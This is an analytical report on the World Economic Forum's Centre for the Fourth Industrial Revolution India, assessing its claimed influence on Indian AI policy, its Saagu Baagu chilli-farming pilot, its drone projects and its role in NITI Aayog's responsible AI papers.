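# The Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution India: its record in AI governance and the criticisms

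## What is C4IR India, and what was it set up to do?

The Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution India (C4IR India) is the World Economic Forum's technology-policy office in India. Prime Minister Narendra Modi opened it in October 2018. Its staff write policy frameworks for new technologies, including artificial intelligence, and test some of their ideas in pilot projects with ministries, state governments and companies. The centre cannot make or enforce rules, so it can influence Indian AI policy only when someone with authority or money takes up what it has written or tested.

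The World Economic Forum (the Forum) is a Geneva-based organisation for public-private cooperation, best known for its annual January meeting in Davos. "Fourth Industrial Revolution" is its label for the changes that AI, connected devices, blockchain and similar technologies bring to work and daily life. In 2017 the Forum opened a centre in San Francisco to work on how governments should handle these technologies. NDTV's *Fourth Industrial Revolution Can Take India To New Heights* (2018) counted the Indian centre as the fourth, after San Francisco, Tokyo and Beijing. Three months after the Indian launch, the World Economic Forum (2019) announced that more than 100 governments, businesses and international organisations had joined the network "to co-design and pilot new policies for emerging technologies". By January 2024 the network had 19 centres, according to the World Economic Forum's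 *Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution Network 2022-2023* (2024).

"Co-design" reflects the idea behind the whole network, multistakeholder governance, in which companies, governments and civil society make rules or policy together through bodies that replace or work alongside state institutions. Ordinarily, a ministry drafts a rule, consults outsiders and is accountable for the result. In a multistakeholder body, the outsiders help write the draft. The resulting framework is not binding until a government adopts it.

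On the Indian side, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) leads on national AI policy and digital rules. The government chose NITI Aayog, the central government's policy think tank, to coordinate the partnership with the Forum. A division under MeitY runs the IndiaAI Mission, the national AI programme that the government approved in March 2024 with about ₹10,372 crore (roughly 104 billion rupees) over five years.

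### The launch promises

In January 2018, the Indian conglomerate Reliance Industries announced that it and the Forum would set up a centre in Mumbai, Firstpost (2018) reported. At the opening in New Delhi that October, Modi said his government was open to policy changes that would help India benefit from the new technologies, according to a news agency report in Eastern Mirror, *Fourth Industrial Revolution to change nature of jobs* (2018).

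In its launch statement, the World Economic Forum (2018) promised that the centre would co-design policy frameworks and protocols with the national government, business, academia, start-ups and international organisations. The centre would test these in pilots, some national and some with the states. The Forum also promised that projects would "be scaled across India and globally." The statement contains no budget, deadline or measure of success.

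NITI Aayog was to coordinate the centre's work among several ministries, and its chief executive, Amitabh Kant, said it would also conduct pilots with the centre. This arrangement gave a small foreign organisation access to ministries it had no authority over. It also makes credit hard to assign, because an idea that reached Indian policy through the partnership could have come from either partner.

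### What became of the first projects

The Forum chose AI, blockchain and drones as the first areas of work.

The AI project aimed to widen access to data so that Indian developers could build AI for education, healthcare and farming. The work gradually shifted towards farming. In August 2020 the centre launched Artificial Intelligence for Agriculture Innovation (AI4AI) with the agriculture ministry, NITI Aayog, MeitY and the state of Telangana, and made data exchanges one of its core elements. In 2021 the World Economic Forum published *Towards a Data Economy*, a white paper on how to build a data exchange, a platform on which organisations share datasets under agreed terms. It sets out five layers: data, consent, provisioning, the exchange proper and the users' applications. For governance it recommends a "Protect, Prevent, Promote" approach, which means protecting personal data and privacy,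 preventing misuse and anti-competitive conduct, and promoting innovation and common standards.

This white paper is the closest thing to a product of the first AI project. In the foreword, Kant and his colleague Anna Roy of NITI Aayog wrote that their organisation had collaborated on the paper and had proposed a data marketplace in its 2018 National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence. So the centre added design detail to an idea that the government's think tank already had.

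A parallel project in Japan made more progress with the national government. The World Economic Forum's *Case Study on Data Markets in India and Japan* (2021) reported that Japan's National Data Strategy cited both the Forum's data-sharing initiative and the concept of data marketplaces. For India, it reported only a collaboration with Telangana and NITI Aayog and a set of recommendations. Two years later, Telangana opened a farm-data platform, the Agricultural Data Exchange (ADeX).

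The blockchain project, which moved more slowly, concerned smart contracts. These are programs that carry out a transaction automatically when set conditions are met, using records that many parties keep jointly. A year after the launch, the centre's blockchain lead, Punit Shukla, described the project as still at the scoping stage. Shukla's *How India's government can build better contracts with blockchain* (2019) explained that a smart contract could pay a farmer's insurance claim as soon as satellite data confirmed crop damage. To do so, it would have to communicate reliably with the satellite data and with India's payment system, neither of which runs on a blockchain. The centre wanted to write the governance framework for such links. NITI Aayog published its own strategy, *Blockchain*, in January 2020, drawing on pilots and consultations from the previous two years. The centre no longer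 lists blockchain among its initiatives.

The boldest promise was a drone survey of farmland. The World Economic Forum's *How India can become a global leader in drone technology* (2018) announced a plan with the state of Maharashtra for "the largest drone mapping operation in history", beginning in two districts in December 2018. The drones would map fields during the winter growing season, and officials and companies would use the data to advise farmers on yields, soil, pests and irrigation. A committee that included civil society would oversee privacy and ensure that the benefits were widely shared. In January 2019 Timothy Reuter, who led the Forum's drone project, told NDTV about a November workshop and uses that the partners were still exploring. No published account of a finished survey has turned up. Maharashtra began a digital farming project that used drones, MahaAGRITECH, in June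 2019, but NRSC's *Digital Agriculture* lists the implementers as the state's agriculture department and two remote-sensing agencies, including NRSC.

The centre's drone work did go ahead elsewhere, for another purpose. Under a programme called Medicine from the Sky, drones carried vaccines, test samples and medical products in Vikarabad, a partly forested district of Telangana. The partners were the state government, NITI Aayog and HealthNet Global, part of the Apollo hospital group. According to the World Economic Forum's *Drones to Save Lives by Providing Urban-Grade Healthcare in Rural Areas* (2022), the drones flew more than 300 sorties in 45 days, including Asia's first long-range vaccine delivery beyond the operator's line of sight. A pilot in the Himalayas followed. The Forum later claimed that the programme as a whole had 25,000 beneficiaries, cut delivery times by 80% and "indirectly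 saved" about 100 lives, but didn't explain how it reached the last figure. It also said eight more states were copying the model. The flights are the best-documented success among the centre's three original areas, though they have little to do with AI governance.

### Legal position, money and staff

C4IR India is part of the World Economic Forum. The Tribune's *India at forefront of age defined by tech evolution* described it in January 2025 as the Forum's liaison office in India, and the World Economic Forum's *C4IR India* page gives that office's address, in a Reliance business park outside Mumbai. The World Economic Forum's *The Fourth Industrial Revolution Network 2024–2025 Impact Report* (June 2026) lists the Forum as the centre's host. This is unusual, since ministries host the centres in Azerbaijan, Oman, Qatar and Rwanda, a government office hosts Serbia's, and the state innovation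 agency hosts Israel's. The Indian centre is not independent, although news reports often repeat the Forum's general description of the network, as The Pioneer's *WEF to launch five new centres for fourth industrial revolution* did in January 2026 with the phrase "independent national and thematic centres".

A centre's host affects how directly it can help put a framework into practice. Serbia's centre is part of the government's IT office and, according to the World Economic Forum, coordinated an entire reform of sick-leave paperwork, including the law, the bylaws and the software. Rwanda's centre helped its host ministry write the national AI policy, which then assigned tasks to the centre. C4IR India has no such position within government. It can convene officials and give them a document, but MeitY or a state government has to act on it.

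The centre's costs and the sources of its funding are not public. Reliance announced the project in January 2018 as a partnership with the Forum and the Government of India (Business Standard, *WEF partners with RIL to open Center for Fourth Industrial Revolution*, 2018), but gave no sums. The Forum now lists dozens of partners for the centre, from ministries to multinationals, but does not identify which ones contribute money. It did disclose that the state government had covered 85% of the costs of a training scheme at its separate Telangana centre.

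The World Economic Forum's *C4IR India* page listed 17 team members in November 2025, with Purushottam Kaushik as head of the centre. A later version, from 2026, listed 13, none with that title. The most senior, Arunima Sarkar, was responsible for initiatives and partner engagement across the wider network. Two of the 13 had AI or data policy in their job titles, and three more worked on farm technology. Even allowing for help from partners and from Forum staff abroad, the team is small next to a national mission with a budget of ₹10,372 crore.

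### How it works, and on what

The centre brings together officials, companies, start-ups, researchers and civil-society groups in what the World Economic Forum calls a multistakeholder community. It helps partners design pilots and expand the ones that go well. It also publishes reports and policy frameworks. According to a 2021 slide deck by the centre's then head, the Forum intends these publications to "influence government priorities, business strategies and public opinion".

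In theory, each method informs the next. The medical drone project came close to that pattern, moving from work on drone rules to test flights and then to a pilot in harder terrain. AI4AI has lately done more research and convening than piloting. For the period from September 2024 to December 2025, the World Economic Forum credited the initiative with two reports, a roundtable in Malaysia, an international webinar, three task teams and a steering council. It listed turning the research into pilots under "next steps". The initiative's main field project, Saagu Baagu, had begun earlier with about 7,000 chilli farmers in Telangana.

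AI4AI is one of the centre's three current AI programmes. The World Economic Forum (2025) describes the second, AI for India 2030, as a national initiative that the centre hosts jointly with MeitY, the office of the government's Principal Scientific Adviser and the technology industry association Nasscom. The third is the AI Playbook, a guide to AI for small businesses, with an accompanying platform named Shift. The Forum cites a target for the guide and platform of supporting one million jobs and adding $10 billion to India's GDP by 2028. The centre's small staff also works on the space industry, air mobility, digital health and energy.

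The Forum repeatedly cites a figure of 1.25 million people when describing all this work. The World Economic Forum's *Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution (C4IR) India* (2025) states that the centre had "directly impacted" that many citizens in six years. Jeremy Jurgens, a managing director of the Forum, said in the same month that the centre had "improved the lives of" 1.25 million, in remarks that The Tribune carried. In June 2026, after seven years, the Forum wrote that the centre's initiatives had "reached" more than 1.25 million. Reaching people is a much weaker claim than improving their lives, and the total had barely changed in nearly a year and a half. The figure is the Forum's own and does not measure the centre's effect on policy.

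Two other Indian centres in the network have similar names, but their results are separate from C4IR India's. The World Economic Forum (2023) and the government of Telangana set up C4IR Telangana for healthcare and life sciences, and the Telangana Life Sciences Foundation hosts it. The government of Andhra Pradesh hosts the Centre for Energy and Cyber Resilience, which dates from January 2026. The Forum has listed both as affiliates of C4IR India, which makes it easy to confuse their work, especially in Telangana. The chilli project and the farm-data exchange are in that state but are part of the national centre's farming work. The life-sciences training scheme there, for which the Forum reports a 72% placement rate, belongs to C4IR Telangana.

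### How to tell whether it had influence

The most direct evidence that a centre like this has influenced policy is that a government has written one of its frameworks into a law, a rule, a budget or a state programme. Meetings, reports and partner lists show only that the centre is busy. Japan's data strategy meets the standard at least in part, since a government document cited the Forum's work. An official's praise in a foreword or a ministry's logo on an event does not meet it.

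Pilots should be judged by whether they grew, and an announced plan to expand does not count as growth. A project that began with 7,000 farmers or one district should later reach more farmers or districts, or gain a permanent place in a state's budget. The evidence should preferably come from someone other than the Forum or its partners.

The hardest question is whether the change would have happened without the centre. NITI Aayog had proposed a data marketplace three years before the white paper on data exchanges, and Maharashtra went ahead with digital farming through its own agencies. A convincing case that the centre made a difference would need more specific evidence, such as a provision that first appeared in one of its drafts, an official with no stake in the partnership who credits the centre, or a similar state that got less done without it.

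## Did its farming pilot work, and did it grow?

Saagu Baagu, the centre's main field project, brought crop advice, soil tests and quality checks to thousands of chilli farmers in Telangana's Khammam district. Its effect on their incomes is much less certain. The Forum reports large gains but has not explained how they were measured. It still lists the planned expansion to 500,000 farmers only as a target.

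### How the pilot worked

The project grew out of consultations the centre held in 2020 and 2021. They showed that companies selling farm technology lacked reliable data and farming expertise, and that serving scattered smallholders cost them too much. Under the centre's AI4AI framework, the state is meant to remove these obstacles while companies provide the services. The state shares its data, lends its field staff and warehouses, opens its existing farm schemes to start-ups, and provides a "sandbox" in which university scientists test new products on university farms. In return, companies are supposed to invest in a crop or district that they might otherwise avoid.

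Telangana was the first state to adopt the framework. The World Economic Forum's *Scaling Agritech at the Last Mile* (2023) describes each partner's role. The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation paid Digital Green, a non-profit that began at Microsoft Research, to carry out the project. Digital Green worked with three start-ups: KrishiTantra tested soil, AgNext graded chillies and Kalgudi ran an online marketplace. The state's agriculture and IT departments managed the project. C4IR India designed the initiative, brought the partners together and drafted rules for sharing farm data, but it did not pay for the services or deliver them.

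Officials first planned a larger pilot. In March 2022 they intended to train 15,000 farmers and divided 21 sub-districts between Digital Green and a second company, DeHaat, according to Telangana Today's *15,000 chilli farmers to be trained under Saagu-Baagu in Khammam* (2022). But Digital Green's group ran the pilot alone, from May 2022 to March 2023.

Farmers could sign up for a WhatsApp chatbot that sent advice matched to the age of their crop, or watch videos at sessions led by local workers. KrishiTantra's machines gave soil test results in 20 minutes, while laboratories took 20 to 25 days. AgNext's machines gave each batch of chillies a quality certificate, so that the price would depend less on a trader's visual inspection.

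About 7,000 farmers registered for the full set of services. By March 2023, 17,408 had attended sessions and received advice, and 3,976 had had their chillies tested. Digital Green Trust's *Annual Report 2022-2023* (2023) gives a higher total of 23,485 farmers reached. A certificate helps a farmer only if buyers accept it, and AgNext held all 35 of its introductory sessions for traders in the last three months of the pilot.

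Some of this would probably have happened without C4IR India. Digital Green was already running a project called EMIRCHA for chilli farmers in Telangana and neighbouring Andhra Pradesh, with Gates Foundation money and the same three start-ups. Saagu Baagu was part of that project. In Telangana, the centre added a closer role for the state government and a plan for sharing data.

### The claimed gains

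The best-known results appear in the World Economic Forum's *AI for agriculture*, an article published after the pilot. It credits the first phase with a 21% rise in yield per acre, 9% less pesticide use, 5% less fertiliser use and 8% higher crop prices. It also reports that income rose by more than ₹66,000 (about $800) per acre per crop cycle, "effectively doubling" what farmers earned. The article cites no study and doesn't explain how the results were measured.

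The Forum's 2023 report lists yield, costs, profit and household income among the things the project would assess, but its chapter on outcomes mostly gives attendance and service counts. The only financial result, based on "the initial period of chilli trading", is that farmers made ₹1,870 more per 100 kg than they did through traditional channels. The chapter has no baseline, sample size or comparison group.

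The other figures probably come from "an evaluation in Telangana" cited in Digital Green Trust's annual report. It found an extra 234 kg and ₹61,391 an acre, but the report does not name the evaluator or include the evaluation in its own list of studies. Digital Green's *National Workshop on Digital Innovations for Chilli Farmers* (2023) cites another study, of EMIRCHA, by Kalgudi, which was a partner in the project whose benefits it was measuring.

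The pilot received an official endorsement in November 2025, when NITI Aayog's national roadmap for farm technology, *Reimagining Agriculture* (2025), called its results "promising" in a single sentence. A footnote named Saagu Baagu but gave no source for the numbers. The roadmap put the price gain at 11% and reported a 9% cut in "input use", where the Forum had reported a 9% cut in pesticide.

| Source | Yield | Price | Inputs | Income |
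|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalgudi's study, cited by Digital Green | not given | up ₹1,250 per 100 kg | 16.4% savings | not given |
| World Economic Forum, 2023 report | not given | up ₹1,870 per 100 kg | not given | not given |
| Digital Green Trust | up 234 kg an acre | not given | pesticide down ₹2,666 and fertiliser down ₹307 an acre | up ₹61,391 an acre |
| World Economic Forum, later article | up 21% | up 8% | pesticide down 9%, fertiliser down 5% | up ₹66,000 an acre |
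| NITI Aayog | up 21% | up 11% | down 9% | not given |

Deccan Chronicle's *Niti Aayog Lauds Telangana's AI Booster for Agriculture* then combined the roadmap's figures with the ₹66,000 and the doubled income, neither of which is in NITI Aayog's sentence on the pilot. The endorsement adds no new measurement, and it is not independent, since NITI Aayog coordinates the government's partnership with the Forum.

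### Do the numbers add up?

The Forum's figures are at least arithmetically possible. A 21% bigger harvest sold at an 8% higher price brings in about 31% more revenue (1.21 × 1.08 ≈ 1.31). For that increase to be worth ₹66,000, a farmer must previously have sold about ₹215,000 of chillies an acre. If the ₹66,000 also includes the savings on pesticide and fertiliser that Digital Green Trust reported, the earlier sales would have been about ₹205,000 an acre.

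Doubling is a stricter claim because it requires an earlier profit of about ₹66,000, and so earlier costs of roughly ₹140,000 to ₹150,000 an acre. Chilli is expensive to grow, so this could be right, but the Forum has not given the earlier sales, costs or profits needed to check it. The calculation also ignores the extra labour needed to pick a bigger crop.

The yield figures raise a different doubt. If the 234 kg and the 21% describe the same gain, farmers had been harvesting about 1,114 kg an acre before the pilot. The Forum's 2023 report puts Telangana's output in 2019–20 at 328,000 tonnes from 210,000 acres, or about 1,560 kg an acre. If so, the pilot's farmers started almost 30% below that state average and were still about 14% below it after the gain.

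One possible reason is that the season before the pilot was bad. If so, yields would have partly recovered even without a chatbot. At Digital Green's workshop in February 2023, Andhra Pradesh's horticulture commissioner, S. S. Sreedhar, spoke of enormous losses from the previous year's weather, and Khammam borders that state. Pests also vary from season to season. Telangana Today reported, in an undated article, that black thrips, a sap-sucking insect, attacked much of Khammam's chilli crop but did less harm than usual because they came late.

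In a market outlook, Telangana's state farm university, PJTAU (2025), described good chilli yields and favourable returns over the previous four years, a period that includes the pilot. That makes a rebound from a disastrous season less likely, but it suggests that farmers outside the project were doing well too. To separate the project's effect from the season's, an evaluator would need yields and prices for similar Khammam farmers who did not take part.

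### What a randomised trial found

Digital Green had already been through that kind of evaluation. IDinsight, a research organisation, ran a randomised trial of its FarmStack system, which combines farm data from several sources. Saagu Baagu later used FarmStack to pass data between companies. *Digital Green FarmStack Evaluation Results* (Slotznick, Singh and Stein, 2021) covers cashew farmers in four districts of Andhra Pradesh. Digital Green offered all of them its usual farming videos. In 250 randomly chosen communities it also sent recorded phone calls and text messages, some with local weather or soil advice, while 82 communities had only the videos. Because communities were assigned at random, a bad season should have hurt both groups about equally.

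The researchers surveyed 2,132 farmers by phone, a little over half of those they tried to reach. The messages led more farmers to adopt at least one of four recommended practices, 49.7% against 41.1% in the video-only group. Average yield was 64.5 kg an acre with the messages and 55.8 kg without, but harvests varied so widely that the difference could be due to chance. To explain the unclear effect on yield, Slotznick and colleagues noted that the messages had started late in the season, that farmers' estimates over the phone were imprecise, and that the practices, mostly homemade sprays and fertilisers, might need more than a year to work or might not work at all.

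The trial also shows why comparing one year with the next can mislead. Bad weather cut the farmers' average harvest from 365 kg in 2019 to 135 kg in 2020, so a before-and-after study would have shown a 63% fall in production after farmers received Digital Green's advice. In a year of recovery, the same method would make almost any project look successful.

This evidence does not prove that Saagu Baagu failed, because the trial measured the effect of adding phone messages to videos for a different crop. Saagu Baagu's chilli farmers also had soil tests, grading and a new way to sell. The trial does show that farmers can follow more advice without a measurable gain in yield. IDinsight's *Supporting Digital Green* reviewed research, including four randomised trials, on the organisation's video programmes. It similarly found that farmers generally learned and adopted more, with mixed results for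 production.

A trial in Khammam would have been feasible. The pilot's funder and its main implementer both had experience of such trials, because the Gates Foundation had supported IDinsight's work on FarmStack. Precision Development's *Customized digital advice can help farmers reduce crop loss* describes a trial among Indian rice farmers that gave randomly chosen farmers access to a phone advice service and kept a control group without it. To stop the advice spreading to the control group, the researchers limited access to 15% of farming households in each village council area.

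### From 7,000 farmers to 500,000

In June 2023 the Forum's target for Saagu Baagu was 100,000 farmers in three to five districts by 2025. Three months later the state raised it to 500,000 farmers, about 70 times the number registered in the pilot. The second phase would cover cotton, chilli, turmeric, groundnut and Bengal gram in ten districts. (The state's own list has ten entries but names Adilabad twice.)

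The Government of Telangana's *Request for Expression of Interest For 'Saagu Baagu' Project 2.0* (2023) invited companies and non-profits to apply to join a list of approved partners. The state would make no payments. Partners would find their own funds and agree fees with farmers' cooperatives and similar groups, and the state could cap those fees if a partner asked. The state would supply data, introductions and help from its field staff on a "best effort basis". A place on the list did not guarantee work.

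That differed from the pilot, in which the Gates Foundation had paid Digital Green to deliver the services. In its 2023 report, the Forum said only that farmers "may begin to pay" for the services as they came to trust them. The pilot had shown that farmers would use subsidised services, but the expansion depended on whether they or their cooperatives would pay enough to attract private money. The terms improved on the pilot in one respect, because each partner had to record conditions at the start and report progress to a state committee every quarter, which could have produced the missing baseline.

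In October 2023, the Telangana government invited bids, although the Forum's later article says that it "expanded Saagu Baagu's scope" that month. The state planned to evaluate the first group by November and sign partnerships by January 2024, but a new state government took office in December. The change may have delayed or weakened the project, though the timing alone cannot show that it did.

The World Economic Forum's *About AI4 Agriculture Innovation*, whose timeline runs to 2026, reports that the first phase reached 7,000 farmers. It gives a target of 500,000 for the second phase but no number reached. In the timeline, the Forum says it "scaled" the project in 2023, but there is no sign yet that the project has served more farmers or gained a lasting place in the state's budget, the usual tests of a successful pilot. The framework has spread in another form, through an agritech policy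 in Uttar Pradesh that the Forum says it helped write.

### The data exchange

The farm-data platform, ADeX, is a more durable product of the partnership. Telangana launched it in August 2023 alongside the Agriculture Data Management Framework, a set of rules under which organisations register as providers of agricultural information, users of it, or both. Government bodies and companies can publish datasets on ADeX, and others can find them and build services such as crop advice or credit assessment. Its first datasets contained no personal information. The Forum supported ADeX's development and drafted the framework, which the state then issued as its own. This formal adoption by a government is stronger evidence of the centre's influence than anything in the farming results.

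During the pilot, Digital Green used FarmStack to share the personal data of more than 6,200 farmers, with their consent, among the project's partners, covering subjects such as land records, insurance and credit. IDinsight studied FarmStack's consent process in mid-2022 and, according to Digital Green Trust, found that farmers poorly understood what consent meant. Only half of those who agreed had watched the video explaining it.

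It is unclear how much people use ADeX. The Forum's timeline lists its launch but gives no number of users. The state has since built a broader platform, the Telangana Data Exchange, with Japan's aid agency. Its support for a public data exchange has thus continued after the change of government, though ADeX's own future is uncertain.

### The drone pilots and the centre's total

Medicine from the Sky, the medical drone programme, has a stronger claim to have grown than the farming pilot, because it followed its Telangana pilot with a second in the Himalayas. Its main benefit, faster delivery, is also easier to verify. Anyone can time a drone and a van on the same route, while a farmer's yield depends on rain, pests and prices as well as advice. However, the programme's published figures come from the Forum.

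The two projects account for about 4% of the 1.25 million people the Forum says the centre has reached, even using the highest count for Saagu Baagu (23,485 farmers) and all 25,000 beneficiaries the Forum claims for the drones. The Forum's goal is for the centre to reach 10 million.

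## What did it change in Indian AI policy, compared with the government's own bodies?

C4IR India's clearest contribution to national AI policy is its part in two papers on responsible AI that NITI Aayog published in 2021. The centre organised the workshop that led to the first draft, and Forum staff contributed to the final texts. But the papers were only advisory. MeitY makes the rules that companies have to follow, and the IndiaAI Mission has the funding. The Forum also says it helped write an agritech policy for Uttar Pradesh, but the state investment agency's published list of policies doesn't include one.

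### The responsible AI papers

India's first national agenda for AI cannot have come from C4IR India, which opened four months after the agenda was released. NITI Aayog released it as the National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in June 2018, OpenGov Asia reported. The strategy introduced the slogan "AI for All", set out a plan for using AI in five public sectors and called for safe and responsible use.

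The centre's involvement began with the follow-up, when it held a consultation workshop in December 2019 from which NITI Aayog developed a working document, according to Justicia's *Towards Responsible #AIforAll in India* (2020). NITI Aayog presented the document to AI ethics experts from around the world in July 2020 and then asked for public comments. NITI Aayog's draft, *Towards Responsible #AIforAll* (2020), carried a disclaimer that it did not necessarily reflect the think tank's views.

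NITI Aayog published its final paper on principles, *Approach Document for India Part 1*, in February 2021. In the acknowledgements, it called the centre its "Knowledge partner" and thanked two Forum staff, Kay Firth-Butterfield and Arunima Sarkar. By 2026, Sarkar was the most senior member of the Indian team. A companion paper published that August, *Approach Document for India* (Satish and Syal, 2021), dealt with putting the principles into practice. It gave the centre the same credit, but Sarkar was the only member of the Forum's staff it thanked by name.

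These credits show that the Forum took part, but not which ideas it supplied. Other outside contributors included Balaraman Ravindran and colleagues at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, who worked on both papers, according to *Responsible AI policy*, a page from the institute's centre for responsible AI (CeRAI). NITI Aayog also drew on similar principles from abroad. By 2021 many governments and companies had endorsed principles such as transparency and non-discrimination, so finding them in an Indian paper reveals little about who proposed them.

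The most concrete proposal was for an AI oversight body. Deccan Herald's *Niti Aayog proposes setting up oversight body for AI* describes the version in NITI Aayog's draft on enforcement, which was open for comment until January 2021. The body would include industry representatives and experts in law, the humanities and social science. It would support research and deal with technical, legal and policy questions, though it might have only an advisory role. In the draft, NITI Aayog attributed the idea to its 2018 strategy, which would make even this proposal older than the centre.

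In 2022 NITI Aayog applied the principles to facial recognition in a discussion paper, this time working with the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, an Indian think tank. In the paper's summary, NITI Aayog wrote that it had begun its consultations on responsible technology with the Forum in 2019. This confirms the centre's early role from the government side, though NITI Aayog was also the centre's official coordinator.

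None of these papers had legal force. NITI Aayog can recommend principles, but companies have to follow them only if a ministry, regulator or public buyer writes them into a rule or contract. The centre had done its best-documented policy work with NITI Aayog, but MeitY was taking over from it as the lead agency for AI by the time of *Pivotal regulatory considerations for AIforAll*, an analysis from the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank.

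### What the government's own bodies control

MeitY can write rules under acts of Parliament, which neither NITI Aayog nor the centre can do. Under the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, a company that fails to safeguard personal data can face a penalty of up to ₹250 crore (2.5 billion rupees). MeitY issued the detailed rules under the act in November 2025. It also writes the rules for online platforms, which risk losing their legal protection for users' posts if they do not comply. In February 2026 it added a requirement to label AI-generated images, audio and video.

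The committee that drafted MeitY's India AI Governance Guidelines, also from November 2025, preferred existing laws to a separate AI act and recommended a governance group drawn from several ministries. The Guidelines are voluntary, but they carry more weight than a NITI Aayog paper because MeitY can later turn parts of them into rules.

The IndiaAI Mission works mainly by spending. By late 2025 it had secured more than 38,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train and run AI models, for start-ups and researchers to rent at subsidised prices. It also set up the IndiaAI Safety Institute, which works with universities and research organisations on testing AI systems and reducing their risks.

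| Body | Legal power | Money | Main AI outputs | Traceable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4IR India | none | not public | workshops, reports, pilots | contributions to two NITI Aayog papers; draft of Telangana's farm-data rules |
| NITI Aayog | none; advises the government | public funds | 2018 strategy, responsible AI papers | first national AI agenda |
| MeitY | writes binding rules | ministry budget | data and platform rules, AI Guidelines | legal duties for companies, with penalties |
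| IndiaAI Mission | none of its own | ₹10,372 crore over five years | subsidised computing, safety institute | more than 38,000 processors for rent |

An office of 13 people is unlikely to match a ministry on these measures, but it could still matter a great deal if its ideas shaped how the ministry used its powers.

### AI for India 2030

The centre's best opportunity to influence MeitY is AI for India 2030, which the ministry co-hosts. The initiative began two months before the government approved the IndiaAI Mission. According to *India's AI journey defined by transformation at the grassroots*, a news agency report in Lokmat Times (2025), the centre leads the initiative, MeitY and the Principal Scientific Adviser's office guide it, and an advisory council with members from several sectors drives the work.

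In October 2025 the initiative released two playbooks and a white paper with support from BCG X, the technology arm of Boston Consulting Group. Business Today's *World Economic Forum launches AI Playbook, Sandbox White Paper* (2025) summarises the proposals.

The farming playbook, *Future Farming in India*, divides the work into enabling AI projects, creating products and delivering them to farmers. It recommends advising farmers in regional languages by text message, voice app and workshop. Much of the delivery would go through existing networks, including the government's local farm-science centres and companies owned by farmers.

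The small-business playbook, *Transforming Small Businesses*, starts from the problem that many owners do not know what AI could do for them. It proposes centres where owners can try the technology, indexes that measure how ready a firm is to use it, and marketplaces of vetted products. Firms that succeed would serve as examples to others.

The white paper covers AI sandboxes, controlled settings in which developers can test products before releasing them. The proposed sandboxes would help start-ups that have a promising model but may lack suitable data, computing power, a way to prove that the model works, or a route to customers. The paper is the closest of the three publications to AI governance, because the tests could give regulators and buyers evidence about a product before people depend on it.

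At the launch, Ajay Kumar Sood, the Principal Scientific Adviser, urged "all stakeholders" to work together on implementation, and S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at MeitY, called the reports "a very good compendium". Neither remark committed the government to including the proposals in a scheme, tender or budget. The centre planned to form coalitions to carry out the proposals and later set measures of their impact.

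Eight months later, in June 2026, the World Economic Forum published an account of the small-business playbook that repeated the ambition of supporting a million jobs but did not mention a ministry or state that had adopted the playbook. Eight months is a short time for a government to turn a report into a programme, but for now the initiative's claim to influence rests on who took part and what they hope to achieve.

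The evidence behind the playbooks also needs careful reading. It comes partly from pilot projects, and the centre's then head, Purushottam Kaushik, has claimed more for its best-known pilot, Saagu Baagu, than the project's own records support. In MIT SMR India's *What the World Economic Forum Collaboration Means for India's AI*, he said it had helped more than 55,000 chilli farmers, over twice the 23,485 that Digital Green Trust reported.

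### The Uttar Pradesh policy

A state policy would be more direct evidence of influence than a playbook. The World Economic Forum's AI4AI timeline lists "Co-developed Uttar Pradesh AgriTech Policy (Cabinet approved)" under 2024. Uttar Pradesh has nearly 240 million people, so a cabinet-approved policy there would be the centre's largest success in changing what a government does.

The state's own records do not confirm it. Invest UP, the state investment agency, lists dozens of policies, on subjects from semiconductors to poultry, but none on agritech. The list is meant for investors and may leave out policies from the agriculture department, so it does not prove that no agritech policy exists.

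One possible match is a headline from October 2024 on Invest UP's news page, "4000 crore Agris Policy for farmers", listed among several reports of cabinet approvals. But the name and the sum both suggest that it refers to UP-AGREES, a state-run farm development project supported by the World Bank. Rediff's *UP Digital Agriculture Policy* also puts the project's cost at ₹4,000 crore. The World Bank (2024) announced the project that December, saying it expected one million producers to benefit and naming investment, finance and modern farming methods among the project's aims. If this is the policy the Forum means, its claim to have co-developed it needs much more explanation.

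The state also launched a "Vision Document for AgTech" at a 2024 summit with the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's private-sector arm, and in partnership with a European Union programme and Google, according to The Statesman's *UP govt hosts Ag-Tech summit to tackle agricultural challenges* (2024). The article does not mention the Forum. A vision document also lacks the standing of a cabinet-approved policy.

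While reviewing UP-AGREES in October 2025, the state's chief minister, Yogi Adityanath, told officials to prepare a digital agriculture policy, Rediff reported. The order makes it less likely that the state already had a comprehensive agritech policy, though the new policy could be separate from an earlier one.

The centre's role in a smaller Uttar Pradesh project is better documented. In the World Economic Forum's *How scaling agritech services is transforming agriculture in Uttar Pradesh* (2025), the state's chief secretary, its most senior civil servant, wrote that the government had set up a Digital Agriculture Export Promotion Council in August 2023 with the Forum as "knowledge partner". The council, which has 18 members from government and business, advises the state and promotes farm technology for crops such as potatoes, mangoes and green peas. Six companies had joined efforts to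 improve supply chains, and about 2,000 farmers had attended training at five nurseries.

The article also credits the state with a 46% rise in exports, towards the council's goal of doubling them. It does not give the starting year, the products covered or an estimate of how much exports would have grown without the council. It also does not mention an agritech policy, although the chief secretary wrote it for the Forum's own website soon after the policy was supposedly approved. The Forum could settle the matter by publishing the policy's title, its date and the parts the Forum drafted.

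### What a traceable reform looks like

The World Economic Forum's centre in Serbia shows what such a record might contain. Workers there used to carry paper forms between their doctor, their employer and the national health insurance fund to claim sick pay. The Forum reports that the centre led the change to an electronic system, starting with defining the problem. More than 500 people took part in public discussions of the new sick-leave law, and more than 3,000 attended information days before the system became mandatory.

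The Forum estimates that the reform saves employers between 750 million and 1.8 billion dinars a year ($7.5 million to $18 million). This estimate warrants caution because the range is wide and the Forum is again assessing its own network. But the claim of influence is easy to test because it involves a named law, a system with users, and specific tasks for the centre.

The same report's case study of AI4AI mentions no law or government policy, although the Forum claims policy influence for other centres. It says Azerbaijan's centre helped shape a national digital economy strategy with more than 50 initiatives, and the separate life-sciences centre in Telangana worked on part of that state's new industry policy. The Forum was therefore willing to report policy changes when it thought its centres had contributed to them, though the case studies cover only a selection of the network's work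 between September 2024 and December 2025.

Serbia's centre had the advantages of being inside the government and working on a narrow administrative problem in a much smaller country. In India, work on AI policy is spread over several ministries and 28 states, so no single reform could settle it in the same way. The comparison therefore does not show that the Indian staff were less capable.

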